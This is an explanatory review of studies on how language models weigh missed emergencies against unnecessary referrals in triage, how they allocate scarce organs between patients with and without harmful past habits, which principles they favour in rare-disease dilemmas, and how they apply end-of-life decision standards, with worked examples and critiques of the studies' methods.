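*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

The threshold depends only on the ratio *M*/*F*. If a missed emergency is *r* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*).

Whether to refer a patient with a 15% chance of needing emergency care depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. If it is five times as bad, the threshold for referral is 1/6, or about 16.7%, and the patient falls just below it. Counting an unnecessary referral as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.85 from referring and 0.75 from not referring. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9.1%. The expected harm from referring is still 0.85, but the expected harm from not referring rises to 1.50, so referral is the better choice. Two doctors who agreed on the 15% could therefore give opposite advice without either making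 a medical error.

The rule allows only two actions, so Yamin and colleagues had to merge the original four levels into "emergency department" and "anything else". The formula therefore assigns the full penalty for a missed emergency both to seeing a doctor tomorrow and to staying at home for a month, even though seeing a doctor tomorrow is safer.

### Recovering the ratio a model acts on

A model's decisions alone do not reveal how it weighs a missed emergency against an unnecessary referral. A model that keeps a patient at home may have given an emergency a low probability, or a fairly high one that still fell below its threshold for referral. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked about every case in two separate conversations, once for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, with no mention of decisions or their consequences, and once for a yes or no on going to the emergency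 department. Using separate conversations kept a model from adjusting its probability to justify a decision it had already given.

If a model referred every patient above 0.2 and nobody below, its ratio would be 4:1. Real decisions are less tidy, so the researchers fitted a logistic model, in which the odds of referral rise with the expected cost that a referral would save:

log odds of referral = *p* × *M* − (1 − *p*) × *F* = −*F* + (*F* + *M*) × *p*

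This is a straight line in *p*, and its intercept and slope give *F* and *M*. In an invented example, an intercept of −2 and a slope of 12 give *F* = 2 and *M* = 10, so the ratio of *M* to *F* is 5:1. Referral is then as likely as not when *p* is 1/6, the threshold derived above. The values of *F* and *M* have no meaning on their own, because their size depends on how erratic the decisions are.

The method comes from a study published two months earlier, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). It tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, ranging from heart disease to infant crying. The cost ratios that the models reported described their decisions badly, which is a good reason not to simply ask a model what its priorities are. With GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, the reported costs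 matched 24% of its decisions, while the recovered costs matched 82%. At high reasoning, the figures were 58% and 75%.

The same study also found a problem with the method. Models could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision, and in some tasks they deferred almost every time. When the researchers added a probability to the prompt, the models became more decisive, and the costs inferred from their decisions changed too. Probabilities and costs are separate terms in the formula, but information about likelihood can also change the values a model appears to hold.

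### What the models did by default

For the triage reanalysis, Yamin and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three developers: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. ChatGPT Health reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini. They ran each model at three reasoning settings, which control how much it works through a problem before answering, for a total of 18 configurations.

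The main analysis used 576 of the 960 original cases, made up of 64 emergencies and 512 non-emergencies. It excluded the 384 cases in which the emergency department and a doctor within 24 to 48 hours were both acceptable. In its published answers, ChatGPT Health caught about 48% of the 64 emergencies and sent about 10% of the non-emergencies to the emergency department. With no priorities stated, the other model families in the comparison caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the non-emergencies to the emergency department.

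According to the supplement to the original study, the 10% represents about 50 false alarms among 512 non-emergency responses. Thirty-five involved patients who needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and 15 involved patients on the border between needing one that soon and needing one within weeks. None involved a patient who could have stayed at home. These errors are mild compared with sending someone to hospital for a sore throat, but the formula counts all false alarms equally.

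To find out whether the models differed in judgement or only in caution, the researchers looked at how well each model's probabilities ranked the patients. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of emergencies caught against the share of non-emergencies wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold moves a model along its curve, catching more emergencies but causing more false alarms.

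Every model ranked the cases well, with AUROCs between 0.95 and 0.99, so Yamin and colleagues suggest that the differences in performance came mostly from implicit preferences about missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals.

They repeated the analysis on 1,248 cases, adding the textbook emergencies and some extra cases involving suicidal thoughts. They also counted the 384 ambiguous cases as emergencies. The AUROCs fell to between 0.86 and 0.94. This doesn't necessarily mean the models' judgement was worse, because in 448 of the 640 cases now labelled as emergencies, the physicians would also have accepted a doctor's appointment within two days.

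### Do models follow a stated cost ratio?

If the weighting is the problem, stating a better one in the prompt should help. Yamin and colleagues gave each configuration seven weightings, from 1:100 (an unnecessary referral is a hundred times worse than a missed emergency) to 100:1 (the reverse). They then inferred the weighting each model acted on and compared it with the one in the prompt.

With reasoning on, GPT and DeepSeek models closely followed the ratio stated in the prompt across most of the range. GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. With reasoning off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to the stated ratio, and their recovered ratios stayed high. The recovered ratios for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction at every reasoning setting but covered a narrower range than the stated ones, especially at extremes such as 1:10 and 100:1.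 A hospital that asked a Claude model for an extreme ratio would therefore get a more moderate one, and asking a small model without reasoning might change nothing.

The prompt printed by Yamin and colleagues lists the costs as numbers, tells the model that it has training in decision analysis, and asks for the decision with the lowest expected cost. This nearly gives the model the formula, although they describe the prompt as ordinary language of the kind that a clinical service might use. The result shows that capable models can apply a numerical trade-off to a medical case. But a nurse manager is more likely to write "if in doubt, send them in", and the experiment did not test instructions like that. The result also does not imply that a model would respond as predictably to an ethical theory or a country's law.

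The models in the earlier study were less reliable. When Yamin and colleagues stated costs for the four diagnostic tasks, the recovered ratios moved away from the target in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25% at minimal reasoning. The later models may be better at this, or two options may be easier than three.

Examples can make a model more cautious even when the prompt doesn't mention the harm from either kind of error. In a March 2025 test, now of historical interest, researchers showed eight models 47 solved vignettes before asking about another one. *LLMs Near Physician Diagnosis but Lag in Triage* reports that the models then under-triaged less and recommended unnecessarily urgent care more often.

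### How much of the failure does the weighting explain?

The way ChatGPT Health weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals may explain some of the emergencies it missed, but the case for weighting as the main cause has several weak points. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge one of them. ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same rate of false alarms. A different threshold only trades missed emergencies against false alarms, so it would not explain this gap. They suggest that the tool may not have followed any one consistent weighting.

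The effect of prompting suggests the same thing. When the prompt stated a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1, the share of emergencies that GPT-5-mini caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold normally increases both, except where the curve is very steep. The instruction may therefore have made the model's decisions more consistent with its own probabilities, as well as more cautious.

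ChatGPT Health also seems to give less weight to safety than the model behind it. Yamin and colleagues place the product near the end of the curve that favours saving resources, yet the default ratios they recovered for the models, including GPT-5-mini, favoured safety moderately to strongly. If GPT-5-mini favours safety when someone asks it directly, its default weighting cannot fully explain why ChatGPT Health missed the asthma attack. OpenAI's hidden instructions and the four-option format could also have contributed. Nobody outside the company can check, because the version that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested is no longer available and OpenAI has not published its configuration. The product's decisions did agree most closely with those of GPT-5-mini at medium and high reasoning, which supports using that model as a stand-in.

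A high AUROC doesn't rule out poor medical judgement either, because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. A model could rank them perfectly but halve every probability. It would then give a patient with a 30% chance of an emergency a probability of 15% and, at a ratio of 5:1, keep her at home. The mistake would come from underestimating the danger, even though the weighting was sensible. Most of the models in the reanalysis were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities did not match how often the cases were emergencies. Errors that seem to come from bad weighting could therefore still come from bad estimates.

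The small number of emergencies also limits what the AUROC can show. The main analysis compares 64 emergencies with 512 non-emergencies, but these are variations on only 4 and 32 vignettes. A model that ranked the two asthma and two ketoacidosis vignettes above most of the others would score very well, but we would learn little about how it handles heart attacks. The larger set includes more conditions, but also the ambiguous labels.

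Results from another test suggest that newer models do differ in judgement. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases and over-triaged 5.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 9.3% and over-triaged 6.7%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and over-triaged 7.3%. ChatGPT-5.5 therefore missed the fewest cases and also made slightly fewer unnecessary escalations, whereas it should have made the most if the models differed only in caution. However, the differences in over-triage were too small to be statistically significant.

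### Did the format of the question cause the misses?

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". In a fuller statement in Medical Economics, the company said it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access to it at the time. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated the objection about realism and argued that complete, orderly vignettes are an easier test than real conversations, because real patients leave things out.

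Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) disagreed in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. They pointed out that patients also describe symptoms wrongly and stress things that don't matter, but that the model can ask questions in a conversation, so the net effect could go either way. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 17 scenarios of their own. Accuracy was 63.6% under exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models received messages written as a patient might write them and could answer freely.

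That supports OpenAI's complaint, but the results on Ramaswamy and colleagues' own prompts were mixed. On the versions that gave only symptoms and history, GPT-5.2 had to answer with a letter and still chose the emergency department in all 16 variations of both the asthma case and the ketoacidosis case. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 7 of the asthma variations and 9 of the ketoacidosis variations. In the team's own version of the asthma case, however, having to answer with a letter made GPT-5.2 answer wrongly in most runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. A forced letter can produce misses, but which model it affects depends on the wording of the case, so the paper's title overstates the finding.

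In a follow-up study, *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect inside three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-8B. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to tell whether a case was an emergency. While a model was processing the patient's description, the probes had an AUROC of 0.95 or higher, whether or not the prompt went on to demand a letter. Just before the model answered, their AUROC fell to 0.80–0.88 in the Gemma models and to about chance in Qwen.

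This resembles Yamin and colleagues' account, in which a sound assessment leads to a poor decision. But Qwen got about three-quarters of the cases right when it answered with a letter, so information about urgency must have reached its answers in some form that the probe missed. Requiring a letter also had an inconsistent effect on accuracy, lowering it by 17 percentage points in the smaller Gemma model and raising it by 10 in the larger one. When the researchers altered the internal features most closely associated with the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed, so they have not shown that those features cause the misses.

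The answer format also complicates the reanalysis's central comparison. ChatGPT Health chose between four levels, one of which was seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, while Yamin and colleagues' models answered yes or no to going to the emergency department. A model that would have picked the middle option has to answer yes or no instead, and may well choose yes as the safer answer. Some of the gap between ChatGPT Health's 48% and the other models' 94% to 100% could come from this, and running the 18 configurations on the original four-option prompt would show how much. The original product can no longer be retested. OpenAI has since announced Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026).

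### Setting a threshold from locally reviewed cases

The formula is unreliable when a model is poorly calibrated. A threshold of 1/6 is right for a 5:1 ratio only if one in six of the cases the model rates at 1/6 is an emergency. Yamin and colleagues propose using local cases to set the threshold instead. Clinicians at a hospital decide how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral, then review a modest sample of cases and judge which were emergencies. The model gives a probability for each case. The hospital then tries different thresholds and keeps the one with the lowest error total, with missed emergencies weighted by the chosen ratio.

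In an invented example, a hospital reviews 300 cases and compares three thresholds.

| Threshold | Missed emergencies | Unnecessary referrals | Total cost at 5:1 | Total cost at 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 28 | 38 | 68 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 45 | 50 | 65 |

At a ratio of 5:1, the hospital would use a threshold of 0.20 instead of the formula's 0.167, and at 20:1 it would use 0.10 instead of 0.048. The hospital could apply the threshold itself and use the model only to estimate the probability, or it could convert the threshold into a ratio and put that in the prompt. The first option seems safer because some configurations responded only weakly to stated ratios.

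The method corrects for a model that consistently states probabilities that are too high or too low, but it cannot repair a poor ranking. In the example, the choice at 20:1 also depends on a single missed emergency, so a hospital would need many more reviewed emergencies before it could trust the result. Yamin and colleagues chose each of their best thresholds to minimise errors on the same vignettes that they used to judge it, so their results for those thresholds are optimistic too.

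The reviewed cases also have to resemble the patients who will use the system. Test sets contain far more emergencies than most services see. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, for example, six models reached 89% accuracy on 50 vignettes, half of which described patients who needed immediate emergency care. Suppose that only 1% of a chatbot's 10,000 users have an emergency. A tool that catches 48% of emergencies and wrongly sends 10% of the other users to hospital would find 48 of the 100 emergencies and cause 990 unnecessary visits. A more cautious tool that catches 95% and wrongly sends 20% would find 95 and cause 1,980. The second tool adds about 21 unnecessary visits for each extra emergency it finds, so it would be the worse choice if missing an emergency is considered 10 times as bad as an unnecessary visit, but the better choice if it is considered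 30 times as bad.

Even a well-chosen threshold can go out of date, because the relationship between the model's stated probabilities and actual emergencies can change when the developer updates the model or different patients start using the service. Yamin and colleagues therefore recommend re-estimating the threshold periodically, which requires clinicians to keep reviewing cases.

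## Whom do models favour when treatment is scarce?

A hospital that sends one patient too many to the emergency department wastes money and staff time but can usually still treat everyone else. A donated liver, however, can go to only one person, and someone who doesn't get it may die. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue that medical facts alone cannot determine who should receive a scarce treatment.

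### Rules for allocating scarce treatment

Persad and colleagues divide the simplest rules into four groups. Some treat people equally, by drawing lots or serving whoever came first. Some favour the worst off, either the sickest or the youngest. Others aim for the greatest total benefit, measured in lives or years of life. The rest give priority for social usefulness, for example to vaccine workers in a pandemic or to past organ donors.

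In an invented example, two patients need the only available liver. A 50-year-old woman would die within days without it and live about 20 years with it. A 25-year-old man, who has another illness, would live about a year without it and about 12 years with it.

| Rule | What it compares | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery (equal chances) | Nothing | Either, with a 50% chance each |
| First come, first served | Time on the waiting list | Whoever joined first |
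| Sickest first (greatest need) | How soon each would die without it | The woman |
| Youngest first | How long each has lived so far | The man |
| Most years of life (greatest total benefit) | Years that the two would live in total | The woman |

If the woman gets the liver, the two patients live about 21 more years in total (her 20 and his one). If the man gets it, they live about 12. But if the transplant would give her only five years, the first total would fall to 6, and the rule would favour him.

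Sickest first and youngest first are both meant to help the worst off, defined respectively as the patients with the least time left and those who have lived the fewest years. Persad and colleagues reject sickest first when the shortage is permanent. In the example, the man will be just as ill in a year, after the liver has gone to someone else. They also reject first come, first served, because it favours people with the money and connections to reach the front of the queue.

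Persad and colleagues' own proposal, the complete lives system, combines the principles of youngest first, expected survival, the number of lives saved and lotteries. It gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40. That would help the man, but the woman's better prognosis would help her. They describe the system as a framework rather than an algorithm. They would use a lottery between patients with roughly equal claims, but not when one stands to gain 40 years and the other four months.

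In the 1960s, committees in Seattle allocated scarce dialysis machines by judging patients' social worth, and critics objected that this favoured parents and churchgoers. Persad and colleagues see a similar danger in rewarding people for healthy habits, since somebody would have to investigate how each patient had lived.

### Do models penalise patients for past behaviour?

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, tested whether models penalise patients for harmful habits. They adapted kidney transplant vignettes from an earlier survey of the public, which gave them human answers for comparison. In the vignettes, Patient A has no history of harmful behaviour, while Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, drug abuse, smoking or poor diet, all of which can contribute to kidney failure.

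The 12 models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B. Seven ran both with and without extended reasoning, so there were 19 configurations. Each configuration answered every version of the vignettes in ten separate sessions.

In the responsibility vignettes, Patient A has already been chosen for the kidney over Patient B because of B's behaviour. Respondents rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) how responsible B was for the behaviour, the kidney failure and not getting the transplant.

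| Patient B's responsibility for | People | All models | Models with reasoning | Models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.43 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.76 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Missing out on the transplant | 3.56 | 3.37 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

Models and people also responded similarly when patient B stopped the behaviour after the diagnosis. The average rating of B's responsibility for missing out fell by 0.89 points among models and 0.79 among people.

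The allocation vignettes asked whether a kidney should go to Patient A, Patient B, or one of them at random. They left out diet. B had stopped the behaviour, was unlikely to relapse, and had the same prospects as A, so the patients had equal need and expected benefit and differed only in past behaviour. People chose Patient A 67.6% of the time, Patient B 3.2%, and random allocation otherwise. The models chose random allocation in 82.6% of their answers. Configurations with reasoning chose Patient A 9.4% of the time, and those without reasoning 24.7%. The models also agreed more strongly than people that it would be unfair to decide based on B's behaviour (5.6 against 3.9 on a seven-point scale).

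Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time and never chose at random. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about a fifth of its answers, which neither fairness nor blame easily explains.

Hosseini and colleagues call the main result a judgment-consequence gap: models rate B as responsible, but this doesn't affect who they choose to get the kidney. The evidence is a little less clear than this suggests, because the nearly identical scores of 4.43 and 4.42 come from the responsibility vignettes. In the allocation vignettes, models rated B less responsible for the kidney failure than people did (3.89 against 5.17 out of seven), partly because in some versions B could not have known the risk. The gap is still large in the fairest comparison, which uses only the versions in which B did know. There, models and people gave similar average responsibility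 ratings (5.07 and about 5.4), yet models chose Patient A 24.2% of the time and people about 71%.

### What changes the models' choice?

Patient B's knowledge of the risk considerably affected the models' answers. When B neither knew the risk nor had an easy way to find out, the models' rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08, and the share of answers favouring Patient A fell from 24.2% to 7.5%. The models were about as lenient when another person or an AI agent had wrongly told B that the behaviour was safe.

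People probably respond less than models to whether Patient B knew the risk, but the difference is likely smaller than Hosseini and colleagues suggest when they say people barely responded. In the original survey, people held B significantly less at fault when B had not known the risk, and the share choosing Patient A fell from about 71% to 62% when B had no easy way to learn of it. Each person also saw only one level of knowledge, while the models saw every level in the same conversation, which would have drawn attention to the difference. Models still responded to B's knowledge when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation.

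Extended reasoning made models hold Patient B more responsible for missing out (by 0.56 points on the five-point scale) and choose at random more often (88.0% of the time, up from 81.5%). Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap. For the allocation choice, the evidence comes mainly from two of the seven models tested both with and without reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose Patient A 32.8% of the time without reasoning and 1.7% with it, and GPT-5.4-mini went from 58.9% to 46.1%. The other five chose Patient A at most 5% of the time with or without reasoning, so their rates had little room to fall.

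The format affected the results more than the reasoning did. When models answered each question in a fresh conversation, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%, so some of the consistency in the main experiment came from having earlier answers in the same conversation.

A model that chooses at random may be favouring a fair lottery or just avoiding a choice between two patients. To separate these explanations, Hosseini and colleagues reworded the random option for five of the models. The models chose it in 79.3% of answers when it read "decide randomly" and 73.5% when it read "flip a coin". When it was replaced with "decline to choose", which gives neither patient a chance, the share fell to 59.1%. The drop suggests that some models favour equal chances. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the option every time under all three wordings, so their answers fit either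 explanation.

The models' explanations suggest that they choose a lottery for reasons of fairness. In 97% of the 279 responses where a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, the model acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because a model that has chosen a lottery has few other justifications to offer, and its explanation may not describe what produced the choice. An earlier kidney study by the same researchers provides better evidence. The patients in that study differed in age, general health and number of dependants, and the models rarely chose to flip a coin, so models don't generally avoid choosing between patients.

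Some models also took smoking into account when it affected the outcome of treatment. In a version about hip replacement, smoking had not caused the joint disease but raised the risk of infection and slow healing after surgery. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of its answers, although it had always chosen at random for kidneys. Most models did not change their choices like this, and the overall difference between kidneys and hip replacements was not statistically significant.

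### Is ignoring past behaviour a mistake?

The people in the comparison were members of the public recruited online, so their answers don't show what transplant clinicians would do. Professional guidance in the United States mostly supports the models. The AMA's *Allocating Limited Health Care Resources* (2022) calls it inappropriate to base allocation policies on a patient's contribution to their illness. It asks doctors to consider urgency, the likelihood and duration of benefit, and the change in quality of life. When patients do not differ substantially in these respects, it recommends choosing among them by an objective, flexible and transparent mechanism. A lottery fits that description, although the AMA doesn't name one. The AMA's *Organ Transplantation Allocation Decisions* (2025) tells doctors to disregard non-medical factors unless they are clinically relevant.

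The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which regulates organ allocation in the United States, addresses harmful behaviour more directly in *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021). Its ethics committee says that a past habit should not by itself disqualify a patient who has dealt with it. Doctors may consider behaviour that is continuing, untreated and likely to make the transplant fail. This guidance is not binding and concerns who may join the waiting list, but the same reasoning applies to the allocation vignettes. Patient B had stopped and had the same prospects as A, so the past behaviour did not affect how well the transplant would work. The American Society of Transplantation also says that similar candidates should have similar access, in its *Statement on Ethics in Organ Transplantation*.

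Professional guidance has not ended the argument. Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler argued in 1991 that it may be fair to give people with alcohol-related liver disease lower priority for a transplant. *Responsibility and Priority in Liver Transplantation* (2009) discusses their proposal and notes that patients with kidney failure can survive for some time on dialysis, while patients with liver failure have no such alternative. A wider theory behind such proposals is luck egalitarianism, which Shaw explains in *Moral Responsibility Scepticism, Epistemic Considerations and Responsibility for Health*. It holds that inequalities due to bad luck are unjust, but that inequalities reflecting choices people are responsible for can be justifiable. Shaw also reports that Britain's National Health Service increasingly restricts treatment for patients with a history of certain unhealthy behaviours, so practice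 does not always follow the AMA's principle.

A common objection to such rules is that they are too harsh, because they abandon people who are already very badly off. *From sufficient health to sufficient responsibility* considers a compromise in which responsibility can count only if counting it doesn't push anyone below a minimum level of health. This could protect a smoker who wants an expensive drug. It helps less when two patients need the same kidney, because whoever doesn't get it will fall below the minimum.

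Doctors would also have to work out how far each patient was to blame. The OPTN committee notes that genes, poverty and early life influence drug use and diet, so a record of heavy drinking is weak evidence of how much choice someone had. *The ethics of making patients responsible* adds that blaming patients conflicts with the ethical basis of the patient-physician relationship. These are good reasons to reject a policy of weighing blame, but they apply less to the vignettes, which state what Patient B did and knew. Someone could consistently give the kidney to Patient A in the vignette and still not want hospitals to investigate patients' pasts.

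Choosing at random was therefore not a failure by the standards of the AMA or the transplant bodies. Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing how the models differ from human opinion, not endorsing either side. They warn that a clinician who sees a model agree that a patient is responsible may expect its recommendation to reflect that judgement. A clinician who follows the AMA's code would expect the recommendation not to depend on responsibility.

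Persad and colleagues argue that an allocation system is legitimate only if people accept it as fair, so public opinion still matters. If two-thirds of the public would favour Patient A, a hospital that gives both patients an equal chance should be ready to explain why. Transplant services also do not normally choose by lottery. When Persad and colleagues wrote in 2009, American kidney allocation depended mainly on waiting time, which the vignettes do not mention.

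### Do models put fairness ahead of the patient?

Fairness can also be a reason not to treat someone. Some gene therapies for rare diseases cost more than $2 million a dose, and a hospital or insurer could spend that money on other patients. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models from 2024 and 2025 handled conflicts in the care of rare diseases. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.

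The researchers had GPT-4.1 write vignettes based on two databases of rare diseases. Each vignette offered two defensible options that favoured different principles. Language models playing a clinician and an ethicist criticised the drafts, and six people with medical or biomedical backgrounds then reviewed the ones that passed. In one of the 208 final vignettes, a 35-year-old woman has a genetic disease that stiffens her legs and makes her fall. She asks for an experimental gene therapy that might help her walk but has left nearly as many patients irreversibly worse as it has helped. Giving it to her favours autonomy, while refusing favours nonmaleficence. The models being tested did not see these labels and had to answer with a single letter.

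Zhao and colleagues calculated how often each model chose a principle when it was one of the two options (its win rate). Justice had the highest win rate in all 11 models, from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. It was not an absolute priority, since the models rejected the justice option in 30% to 43% of the cases that offered one.

Each principle's win rate also depends on which principles it was paired with. No vignette in the final set paired justice with nonmaleficence, because all the drafts that did so failed the checks. Justice was paired only with autonomy and beneficence, so the results cannot show that models put fairness ahead of avoiding harm. Zhao and colleagues have not yet given the vignettes to clinicians, though they plan to, and doctors might choose justice as often as the models do, or more often.

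The paper's title says that models prioritise "equal resource distribution" over benefit to the patient. Zhao and colleagues divided justice into need, equity, equality and overall benefit, and equality accounted for the largest share of the justice choices. But they define equality by whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model might refuse to fund the therapy because the same money could help more patients, which Persad and colleagues would count as greatest total benefit. This differs from the preference for lotteries that Hosseini and colleagues found, although both could be described as equality.

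Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models respond little to how ill a patient is, but they did not test this, which would have required making the patient sicker while keeping the rest of the vignette the same.

### Does it matter who makes the decision?

Each vignette named a decision-maker, which Zhao and colleagues classified as a committee, a medical team or an individual. They measured how closely the type of decision-maker was related to the principle that models chose, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The value was 0.504, which they describe as large, compared with 0.206 for the type of patient (such as an adult deciding for herself or a child whose parents decide), 0.181 for the patient's age and 0.067 for which model was answering.

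Zhao and colleagues analysed the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to see how the choice of decision-maker affected which option the models chose. Compared with cases where a committee decided, the odds that the models chose the autonomy option were 5.71 times as high when an individual decided (95% confidence interval 3.41 to 9.56) and 3.72 times as high when a medical team decided. The odds that they chose the beneficence option were 4.23 and 3.46 times as high, respectively. The odds for nonmaleficence did not differ significantly. Zhao and colleagues call this pattern an authority bias and say that models favour autonomy when the patient decides, the patient's welfare when clinicians decide, and justice when a committee decides.

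One problem with this interpretation is that the "individual" roles are single clinicians, such as a neurologist or a surgeon, not patients. The results may therefore reflect one doctor deciding alone more than a patient deciding for herself.

A more serious problem is that they compared decision-makers across different vignettes instead of varying the decision-maker within a case. The vignettes also differed in many other ways, including which principles were in conflict. The numbers of vignettes below are calculated from the percentages and response counts that they report.

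| Decision-maker | Vignettes | Vignettes with a justice option |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | 124 (59.6%) | 108 |
| Medical team | 37 (17.8%) | 9 |
| Individual | 47 (22.6%) | 2 |

Models could rarely choose justice when an individual was deciding, because only two of those vignettes offered it. A model choosing at random would pick justice in about 44% of the committee vignettes and 2% of the individual ones. Much of the association could therefore come from how GPT-4.1 wrote the cases. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance makes their estimates for justice unreliable.

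The same imbalance affects their results for autonomy and beneficence. Committee vignettes usually set those principles against justice, which models tended to prefer, while individual vignettes almost never did. Suppose, as an invented and extreme example, that a model chooses autonomy 30% of the time against justice and 70% of the time against nonmaleficence, whoever is deciding. If every committee vignette set autonomy against justice and every individual vignette set it against nonmaleficence, the odds of choosing autonomy would be about 5.4 times as high in the individual vignettes. The pairings alone would then produce a ratio close to the reported 5.71. Nonmaleficence was never set against justice, and it was also the principle for which Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect.

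Models' answers may still depend on who is deciding. A fair test would keep the patient and the two options fixed and change only whether a committee, a team, a single doctor or the patient has to choose.

The effect would not always be a fault, even if such a test confirmed it. Someone considering a costly treatment for herself has no duty to balance a hospital's budget, while an allocation committee has to compare her claim with other people's. The AMA similarly holds that a physician's first duty is to their own patients, but that policies for allocating scarce treatment should be fair to all patients. A model that helps each person with their own task should therefore sometimes give them different answers. It would be a fault, however, if the model told a doctor to request a therapy and told the committee to refuse it, without telling either that the answer depended on who was asking.

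## What do models advise near the end of life, and do they follow the patient's values?

When a hospital has enough beds, ventilators and money, how long to keep treating someone who is unlikely to recover depends mostly on what that patient would accept for a chance of living longer. Researchers have tested whether models' recommendations change with the patient's values, and some ethicists have proposed using models to predict those values when the patient can no longer express them.

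### What has to be decided, and by what standard

When a patient on life support is not improving, the team can continue treatment, withhold new treatments or withdraw existing ones. It can also begin a time-limited trial, continuing treatment for an agreed period, such as a week, and then deciding again based on the patient's response. A trial is most useful when the prognosis is unclear, because the extra time may show whether recovery is realistic.

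A resuscitation order specifies whether staff should attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the patient's heart stops. Fewer than one in five patients whose heart stops in hospital live to go home, and about 40% of the survivors have substantial neurological damage. Many people expect better odds. Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found in *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* that older adults in Switzerland who overestimated survival were more likely to want CPR.

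In an advance directive, a person records which treatments she would want or refuse if she lost the capacity to make her own decisions. Most people never write one. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that those who do often fail to anticipate the situation they end up in.

The public often confuses assisted dying with other end-of-life practices. *Individual characteristics influencing the general population's level of knowledge of end-of-life practices* reports that 27% of the 946 people surveyed did not distinguish withholding treatment from medical aid in dying. Almost 40% made the same mistake about continuous palliative sedation, in which doctors keep a dying patient unconscious to relieve suffering. A patient who tells a chatbot she is against euthanasia may therefore not mean that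 she wants to stay on a ventilator.

When a patient cannot speak for herself and left no directive that settles the matter, the usual standard is substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had been able to, and the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. The Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* explains that doctors act in the patient's best interests when an emergency leaves no time to find out what she would have decided.

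These standards can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a man often said that he would rather die than live with dementia. He now has dementia, seems content and catches pneumonia. Substituted judgment may favour withholding antibiotics, while his best interests, judged by how he is living now, may favour giving them. A model that recommends antibiotics may therefore be applying the best-interests standard rather than misreading his wishes.

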